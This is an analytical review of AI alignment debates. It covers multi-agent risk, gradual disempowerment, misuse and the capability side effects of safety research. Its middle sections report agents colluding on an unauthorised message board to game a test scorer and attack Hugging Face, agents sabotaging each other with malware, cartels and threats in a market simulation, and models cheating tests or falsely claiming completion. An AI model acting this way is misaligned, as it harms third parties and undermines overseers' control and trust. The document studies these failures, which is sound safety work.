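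Christiano would not call that executive aligned. He saw keeping the directors happy from day to day while moving further from what they really want as a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. But he also expected many customers to be reasonably satisfied with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, so commercial incentives might not produce a safe level of alignment. His forecast is therefore close to Critch's. Much of their disagreement is about whether a system that satisfies its buyers counts as aligned, and therefore whether the remedy is better alignment or better bargaining.

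Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, gave a political reason to doubt the story. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for roughly 40% of the world economy, and their governments regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest about what was coming, a handful of leaders could force a slowdown to save their own lives. Critch was less confident. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing each other into extinction this century by gradually giving up control over their technology, and at most about 3% on a single system taking over the world.

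Shulman's answer works only if the advisers are competent as well as honest. Another participant imagined military systems that sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats because they are bad at bargaining. Leaders trust the systems because they excel at other things, and the threats set off a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman thought that a system powerful enough to be given that job should be able to forecast the danger. That seems likely but not certain, because a system could be much better at logistics than at judging an enemy's resolve. Loyal systems could then still cause a catastrophe, without anybody knowingly accepting the risk.

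### Gradual loss of human influence

Critch's story depends on resources running out or a war starting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which people lose influence simply because nobody needs them. David Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, is one of its six authors.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long without failing. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If AI replaces most workers, households lose the wages that let them influence what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to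 represent its citizens, and strikes have no force if machines can do the work.

When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. They might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its owner, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. They expect competition to push even reluctant firms to reduce human oversight, since close oversight will make them slower than firms without it.

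The process could look like prosperity for a long time. Suppose people's total income grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 10%, with more and more of it consisting of machines doing business with machines. After 30 years people are 81% richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to about 6%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable.

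The best reply comes from Christiano's default routes. People who lose their wages do not automatically lose their votes, property or legal rights, and they would have capable AI systems to help them use these. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still receive income from capital, redistribution or a universal basic income. Voters who see their position weakening could tax machine income while they still have the power. This reply is strongest early on and where ownership of AI is widespread. It is weaker where a few companies own the systems, because most people would depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer needs their labour.

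The gradual scenarios can also be challenged because, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes, they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Slow disempowerment leaves more time for warning signs than a sudden takeover does, and people who notice them might interrupt the process. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that each year of decline also weakens the people who would have to interrupt it. The outcome then depends on whether voters become alarmed before they lose the ability to act, and neither side has measured this. A century of stable labour income is some evidence that economies adapt to automation. But earlier machines replaced particular tasks, and people could move into more complex ones, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with machines that could do nearly all cognitive work.

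### Faithful service to a malicious user

A system can also serve its user perfectly when the user wants to hurt people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this danger in *Misalignment or misuse?* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive work. They think misaligned AGI could well seize power. But aligned AGI would give great power to whoever directs it. A would-be dictator needs a system that reliably follows a long plan, and nobody can rely on AGI to do that if it pursues its own goals.

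Alignment here means agreement between a system's goals and those of some group, the "alignment target", which might be a company, its customers or all of humanity. If the target is a small group, the definition doesn't require the system to protect anyone else. Alignment is static if the system's goals match the target's today, and dynamic if they continue to match as the target's goals change. Dynamic alignment protects better against an AI takeover, but it is also more useful to someone whose plan takes years.

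Two common training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, usually aim to make models helpful, honest and harmless. In the first, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that rate highly. In the second, another model gives the feedback. Harmlessness training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but when that training fails, helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to a criminal. Someone who can retrain a model may also be able to undo its refusals cheaply. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

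Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also give the best reply to their own argument. If the alignment target includes everyone whose interests matter morally, no one is left outside it for the system to harm. A system might also be aligned well enough not to seize power but not so well that one person could use it to rule. So alignment does not necessarily make misuse more likely. Whether it does in practice depends on which techniques developers use and who has access to the model.

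In practice, the inclusive version is hard to secure. Companies can train their own models to respect everyone, but anyone who steals a model could use the same methods to align it with themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore recommend robustness research, methods for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance. The evidence they cite on how much current models add to a criminal's abilities was mixed. Two 2024 studies found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with and without a language model, though company reports from 2025 suggested that newer models did help.

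A malicious user can exploit the division of work among AI systems. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recounts a 2025 case in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude to break up a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave the tasks to other Claude agents. Each agent helped with something that looked acceptable, and the monitoring of individual tasks missed the campaign. Agents that could see the whole campaign might have prevented this, but more obedient agents would not have.

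### Experiments on groups of agents

Will Anderson is research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on the safety of interacting AI systems. He describes several experiments on whether good behaviour in one system carries over to a group. They mostly give reasons to doubt that it does, though they were run in small artificial worlds and some of the bad behaviour came from particular training choices.

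In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market, AI agents compete to make money. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude to do business tasks and to resist manipulation by hostile agents, which any customer would want. In the simulation, it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened its rivals and refused to pay refunds. When Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared, which suggests that the training had caused it. The result suggests that a developer can make a model better at protecting its user's interests but worse for everyone else who deals with it, as Critch feared. It also suggests that developers can fix such behaviour by retraining the individual model, as Christiano would expect.

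Anthropic also placed several Claude agents in a shared codebase and told each to convert the code to a different programming language. The agents often tried to stop or shut down the others, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malicious software. No agent had a malicious user, and the goals were trivial. A person given the same job would probably have asked which language to use. This could be called a single/single failure, since no sensible user would want malware in the codebase, but testing each agent alone would not have revealed it because there would have been no other agents to sabotage.

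How a group's size affects what it can do is less clear. Anthropic compared a coordinated swarm looking for software vulnerabilities with independent agents, each assigned a different part of the code. Both found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same number of tokens, the units of text that models process. Anderson thinks coordination would help more in a real attack, where agents can act in parallel before defenders respond and one agent's finding can prompt another to look in the right place.

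The academic studies that Anderson cites also have mixed results. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the underlying model did on its own. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that does not. But in a 2026 study of how misaligned ideas spread between agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found the risk easy to reduce with current methods. Anderson suspects that ideas capable of spreading in a real swarm are hard to simulate, which would make that result too optimistic.

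These findings do not show whether more capable models generally cooperate better or worse. Better alignment with a user can make a model a tougher competitor, and skill at working with other agents is good only if the joint project is good. Developers now train models to work under a coordinating agent because customers want help with large tasks. OpenAI believes this training helped cause the most serious case so far of AI agents working together against their instructions.

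### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone. Many had impossible tasks. The test's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

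The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Their collective effort to get around this check took several days and included the attack on another company.

The collective was well organised. One agent sent hundreds of work assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Agents developed conventions for holding or vetoing an action, and at least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages. Some recruiters persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks. METR noticed no free-riding. Within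 days, the agents had built rudimentary institutions that did not include humans, whereas Christiano had expected AI systems to join existing human institutions.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a real researcher about access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Such restraint was rare. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

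METR also had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
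| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

These counts are rough. METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the data. METR's staff caught several errors in the model's analysis and expected that others remained.

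### A group failure, or one failure many times over

The incident could be a failure of the group, in which agents did together what they would not have done alone. Participation supports this view. Of the 533 agents active on the board in the hours before the attack, about 20% had joined before one agent confirmed that a method worked, after which the proportion rose rapidly, to more than 90% in the end. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR concluded that the agents reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some were willing to sacrifice their own chances.

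Alternatively, a single misaligned model may have been running hundreds of times. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, so 700 attackers are much weaker evidence of group influence than 700 different people would be. Agents usually found the board while already looking for ways to cheat. Nearly all the agents in METR's sample wanted information about the scorer, while only 21% mentioned helping others. Participation could also have risen suddenly because a proven method attracts agents that already want to cheat, whether or not they care what their peers are doing.

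Both accounts are probably partly right. If only one agent in a thousand would attempt such an attack alone, we would expect about one attacker among 1,200 isolated agents, with a 70% chance of at least one. If that agent can post its discovery where the others will read it, hundreds may follow. In that case, the attack starts with an individual fault and spreads through communication, so fixing either could have prevented an attack on this scale. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, though, and if most agents would have attacked alone given the same information, communication mattered mainly because it helped them succeed.

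The incident is weak evidence for Critch's strongest claim, that AI systems could each serve their users well and still cause a catastrophe together, because these agents were not serving OpenAI well. Their instructions allowed only one way to solve the task, and an agent that respected them would not have joined the attack. Christiano could fairly argue that better single/single alignment would have prevented it. The incident is stronger evidence against assuming that a small fault in individual agents will stay small when they can communicate. It also shows that agents' failures can be highly correlated, which an estimate that assumes independent errors would miss.

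Researchers could separate the explanations by giving the same model the same impossible tasks under different conditions. Some agents would work in isolation, some would receive technical information from others, and some would also learn that their peers were misbehaving. If isolated agents misbehaved as often as those that knew what their peers were doing, the cause would lie mostly in the individual model. METR's investigation was not designed to test this. OpenAI's agreement with METR also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

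In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a smaller case involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. During cybersecurity testing, copies of the model coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories, and the model pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. So the tendency is not confined to one company's model, though both cases came from security tests that rewarded agents for breaking into systems.

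### Missing tests

Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no individual member has. Developers still mostly test models one at a time. When Anderson reviewed the evaluations in late August 2026, the only multi-agent evaluations he found in any system card were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Claude Opus 5.

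Single-agent tests might reveal a willingness to cheat or to follow dubious suggestions, but they can't show how a swarm of agents would develop or what it could achieve. Most monitors also examine only one agent's record at a time, and Makins and colleagues showed that this fails when someone splits a harmful task among several agents.

Better tests would have to look for opposite faults. Training agents to cooperate can make them too ready to abandon their own task for one the group assigns, while training them to compete can encourage threats and fraud. Anderson also warns that penalising such behaviour with an automated grader could teach models to hide it if it still earns them high rewards. A developer who responded to the Hugging Face incident by training agents to ignore their peers might produce agents like those in Anthropic's shared codebase, which were so committed to their own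 instructions that they attacked each other.

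## How safety research speeds up AI development, and what it gets back

An AI agent that doesn't sabotage its colleagues is safer and easier to sell than one that does. Much alignment research has both effects, because getting a system to do what people want also makes it more useful to customers. Revenue attracts investment, which pays for computing power and researchers, and it also draws in competitors. Research meant to make AI safer may therefore lead a company to build a dangerous system sooner.

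Researchers call an increase in AI systems' general ability a capability externality when it is a side effect of safety research. Some safety research adds ability directly. For example, a finding about how a network processes text might suggest a design that can handle longer documents. Other research makes existing ability easier to use. Suppose a model has read enough to answer a tax question but replies with more tax questions, because it learned to imitate web pages and many of them are lists of questions. Training it to answer adds no tax knowledge but makes it a product people will pay for. Ability increases only later, if the company spends the revenue on a stronger model. Even then, the safety research may not have caused the increase, since customers might have accepted a cruder method and investors might have funded AI anyway.

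### Human feedback, from a backflip to ChatGPT

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", on training systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one closer to what they wanted. A second program, the reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted these choices. If clips A and B score *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person picks A is

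*P*(A) = e<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>*r*<sub>B</sub></sup>),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The robot then practised whatever raised its score. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of human work, taught it a backflip.

Christiano gives his own account of the safety motive behind his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He expected the simple version of RLHF to run into problems eventually, because people can't judge everything a capable system does. He wanted a working version so that researchers would start fixing those problems.

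Geoffrey Irving built up a team at OpenAI that applied the method to language models. Christiano later took over the team, and Ryan Lowe led the work of putting the results into production, which led to InstructGPT in 2022. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, though it hadn't learned more about the world. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and launched it in November 2022. According to a Reuters report that a commenter quoted under Christiano's post, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

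It is unclear how much of that success came from human feedback. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this debate took place, argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3, and that a free chat interface mattered more than the training method. He thought ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates examples of good dialogue, would have had a very similar effect.

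Two comparisons bear on this question, but neither settles it. OpenAI trained one 2022 model, text-davinci-002, to imitate the outputs reviewers had rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement in the newer model. But the two models may have had different training data, and the older one also learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't show what a model with no human feedback would have been like. The other case is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka called it economically unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another writer's guess. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

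### Supervising each step of an argument

"Let's Verify Step by Step", which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. Outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer. Process supervision has people mark each step as right or wrong, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out doesn't get full marks. Lightman's team collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps. To test the reward models, a language model wrote many solutions to each problem in a set of competition problems, and each reward model picked the one it rated highest. The pick was correct for 78% of the problems with process supervision and 72% with outcome supervision.

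Lightman and colleagues also argued that grading steps has a safety benefit, because it rewards reasoning people have endorsed instead of anything that happens to reach the right answer. Safety methods often reduce performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. They pointed out that the tax was negative in this case, since the method that looked safer also solved more problems.

The link from that work to later reasoning models is much weaker. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its credits list Lightman and his co-author Karl Cobbe among the foundational contributors, but OpenAI's announcement didn't say whether the training graded individual steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method for a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded correct final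 answers and proper formatting. It also tried reward models that graded individual steps, but reported that these attempts were unsuccessful, partly because the steps were hard to define and the model could exploit the grader.

So reasoning models did not need process supervision. Lightman's work may still have sped up their development by convincing OpenAI that training models on their reasoning would be worthwhile, but this is a guess. If it did, safety gained little in return, because DeepSeek got strong reasoning without the step-by-step checking that had attracted safety researchers to the method.

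### Interpretability and the hungry hippos

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained network. Researchers at Anthropic found components they called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. *Interpretability externalities case study* (2023) traces how this finding reached researchers who design new networks. "Hungry Hungry Hippos" (December 2022) proposed an architecture named H3 and credited the induction-heads work as inspiration. The paper on a follow-up architecture, Hyena, also credited it.

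H3 replaces most of the attention in a standard model. Attention compares every word with every other, so for a text of *n* words its computation grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>, while H3's grows as *n* log *n*. Going from 1,000 words to 100,000 multiplies attention's computation by 10,000, but H3's by only about 170. If H3 worked as well as attention, it would directly make models much more capable.

The architects acknowledged the inspiration in print and confirmed it when asked, but it is less clear whether it made much difference. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, replied to the case study that no real advance had come from any such claim, especially none that persisted as models grew. He added that one lasting advance could have a very large effect, so past failures shouldn't be very reassuring. State-space models, which include H3, have done better since he wrote. Tri Dao, one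 of H3's designers, later co-developed Mamba, which also used an induction-heads task as a test, and AI21 and Nvidia have built Mamba layers into released models. Nobody has shown how much later Mamba would have arrived without Anthropic's finding.

### Whether to publish

The H3 paper was one reason that Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They saw strong reasons to publish by default. Safety researchers need to build on one another's work, newcomers need to find it, and authors are more careful when they expect criticism. But an interpretability result might contain a design idea, inspire one, or give developers a tool that speeds up their experiments. They suspected that these dangers grow in proportion to how useful the research is for safety. If so, early interpretability research might have been harmless only because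 its tools were not yet good enough to help anyone.

They recommended deciding case by case. A researcher with a fundamental insight into how networks work would first share it with a few trusted people, while one who had found another example of a known mechanism could publish freely. They advised caution in doubtful cases because nobody can take back a publication. They also warned against relying too much on past experience, since a few results probably account for most of the impact, and five harmless papers are little evidence that a sixth containing a breakthrough would also be harmless.

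The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted for their post disagreed widely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment non-profit, wanted a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other, kept them from outsiders and promised not to use them to build stronger systems. Richard Ngo thought that publishing almost all of this work was straightforwardly good. Stephen Casper pointed out that many interpretability methods make networks perform worse, and that it may be best to avoid work that is too dangerous to publish. One commenter on the post thought no special rule was needed, because the ordinary advice not to advance capabilities already covers interpretability papers that would clearly do so.

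A reply in the discussion of the *Interpretability externalities case study* shows why a shared insight won't necessarily do more for capabilities than for safety, even if more people work on capabilities and the problems there are easier. If there are many easy ways to improve a model, one more adds little, whereas one workable approach to a problem that nobody knows how to solve is worth a great deal. Critics of open publication often argue for these reasons that any shared insight will do more for capabilities, but this is true only if the insight leads to improvements that developers would not have found otherwise.

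More recent examples lean towards openness, though they don't show what laboratories keep to themselves. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay published at Stanford, credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements and urges researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to improvement. The essay argues for the field's worth by citing what Hobbhahn and Chan had treated as a hazard. In August 2026 a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme released the code for an automated system that searches for better training methods. The system works on safety scores, but others could presumably give it different scores.

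### Putting a number on the lost time

In a 2023 post, Christiano tried to work out whether research on human feedback had done more good than harm. He argued that safety researchers had probably contributed only a small share of total AI progress, because they were a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He would "wildly guess" that his own work in 2017–2020 put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not the top ten, and that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days, which matches his estimate that he had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

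Habryka thought the damage was much larger, because ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that this had led to about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano found this unreasonable until Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made the increase 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and thought it might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two. Habryka believed the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI spending because more of it went directly toward developing general intelligence. He also thought there was a small chance that the race had a far greater effect.

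| Cause | Estimate by | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on human feedback and early language models | Christiano | A few days |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his figures the method sped up AI development by at least four to eight weeks. All these numbers are guesses, and they measure only time. Habryka worried more that ChatGPT had drawn in large companies that he considered less careful than the existing laboratories, and that their entry would make regulation harder.

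Christiano also argued that early work on RLHF helped safety research, because researchers can't do much about hard alignment problems before they have a basic solution to study. More ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, whose verdicts become the training signal. But he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considered this the best argument that the early work had achieved little, since most of the follow-up research had to wait for bigger models and researchers could have worked on other things until someone else developed RLHF.

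Christiano's main defence is that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. One commenter objected that if so, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if not, it did harm. Christiano answered that most science consists of doing things sooner, and that one still has to weigh the harm against the benefits. But doing something sooner need not bring forward the harm and the benefit equally. Researchers who develop a method two years before anyone can sell it gain two years of study without helping the market, whereas a method developed just as models become good enough to sell helps the market at once. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing for the 2017 robot than for InstructGPT.

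Christiano also thought that much of the delay from avoiding RLHF would have been lost later, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then hurried to catch up once they noticed. A commenter asked whether society might instead use the delay to decide not to hurry. The commenter also doubted that safety research would go better with more advanced AI around, since reckless people could use it too. Christiano's view depends on his expectation that most useful safety work will happen when systems are close to being dangerous, in which case losing a few weeks in 2022 did little harm.

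### Research that can't be hurried

Some safety research may need a long time however many people work on it. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022) objected to colleagues who said that their work advanced capabilities a little but alignment more. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, because each step within a piece depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it completes all 900 years of parallel work, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces.

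In this model, losing one year does no harm, but losing a second makes success impossible. Real researchers don't know when AGI will arrive, so each lost year lowers their chance of success somewhat. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now, and the parallel work has an 80% chance of success regardless of the date. The pieces that take 25 years then have a 75% chance of being ready in time. If the two chances are independent and safety needs both kinds of work, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. A project that brings every possible date forward by two years cuts the first chance to 65%, so it must raise the second to more than 92% to break even. If the parallel work were already 95% likely to succeed, even raising that to 100% would not make up for the two lost years.

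Soares thought research that observes how current systems behave is the easiest to do in parallel, because many people can make observations at once. In theoretical work on how minds and optimisation work, more of the steps have to happen one after another. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds up around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to see past it, replaces those concepts. If alignment needs three such rounds, a crash programme in the final five years won't be enough. He did not ask researchers to stop all work that might advance capabilities, and he felt more positive about some theoretical research despite that risk.

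Soares's conclusion depends on the claim that slow theoretical work is necessary. One commenter on his post thought that practical alignment methods might be enough if they stayed ahead of each generation of systems, with today's aligned models helping to align the next. Another asked whether building AGI also involves steps that must happen in sequence. If it does, and safety researchers contribute only to work that can be done in parallel, they may not bring AGI forward at all. This commenter guessed that Soares thinks few sequential steps towards AGI remain, which would make the situation as lopsided as he fears.

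The boundary between the two kinds of research can also move. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that technological progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing it up and combining the results. Its example of such means is teams of AI agents, which let one project make productive use of more computing power at once. AI could also shorten work that has to happen in sequence. If a system were good enough at theory to do a theorist's thinking ten times as fast, 25 years of thought would take two and a half.

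### Stronger models as safety researchers

The best recent evidence on what AI can contribute comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models: sycophancy, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

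Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any score. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. On each of three to five benchmarks, a separate program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The program then took the geometric mean of these results. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, and no progress on one of them gives zero. The evaluation also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

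The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. So the agents were not simply learning to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

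The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The humans had up to eight hours to write down a single idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, while the humans had about four ideas per fault. If all 150 methods were equally good, random variation alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A researcher who could see the results might have fixed that in an afternoon. Researchers at leading laboratories might also have produced better ideas. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which is some evidence that they didn't lack ideas.

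In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some of that training, and Sonnet 5 was directly trying to raise the score on this audit.

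In every case people had decided what to measure, and the agents only had to raise the score. Soares would class most of this as parallel work, which he never thought was the bottleneck. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain why the rest may be harder to automate. They focus on research that has no clear test of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a much stronger model is safe to release. Agents that learn from human approval will make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

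Combining good studies can also go wrong. Suppose ten studies find a model safe and each has a 10% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, and a reviewer could check every study without finding a flaw in its reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share more of these hidden assumptions than human researchers do, because many of them are copies of one model.

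Open cheating is easier to deal with for now. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and most of those agents had only resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis and colleagues cite worse behaviour when developers set impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

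### Whether this is a reason to go faster

Stronger models may be able to do safety research, but speeding up AI helps safety in this way only if it brings the useful models forward by more than the dangerous ones. Suppose models become useful as safety researchers in year 5 and dangerous in year 8. Speeding up everything by a year moves these dates to years 4 and 7. People still have three years with capable AI assistants, but they lose one of the years before that. A commenter on Soares's post asked a defender of safety research that speeds up AI why they expected the useful models to be brought forward by more, and the thread contains no clear answer.

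Stronger models could speed up capability research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues were able to try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. They warn that some faults may appear only when agents work for days, which would make each test slow while capability research keeps its quick feedback.

Automated research weakens one argument against speeding up AI development, which is that there will never be enough skilled people to find and fix ordinary faults before release. With agents at $4 an hour, the shortage is more likely to be of tests than of skilled workers. Chen and colleagues found that improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised, so each new fault needs several good tests. People can start writing these now, with existing models.

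## Measuring whether a line of work adds more safety than capability

Human feedback made language models both better behaved and easier to sell. To judge whether research like this reduces the overall danger from AI, we have to compare the two effects. Most attempts to do so start from an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, he argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not for destructive machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, because a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce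 the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. He generally considered advances that help attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security.

Other writers have since generalised the idea as "differential progress", which a post for Convergence Analysis considers even more useful. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues name three kinds of technology that reduce risk: defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine is defensive because it makes people less vulnerable to a virus without making the virus itself less dangerous. A seat belt is a safety technology because it makes the car itself less deadly. Wind power is a substitute for coal, with similar benefits and less pollution. For AI, the equivalents might be software that blocks AI-written malware, alignment training, and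 a narrow tool that a company uses instead of a general agent.

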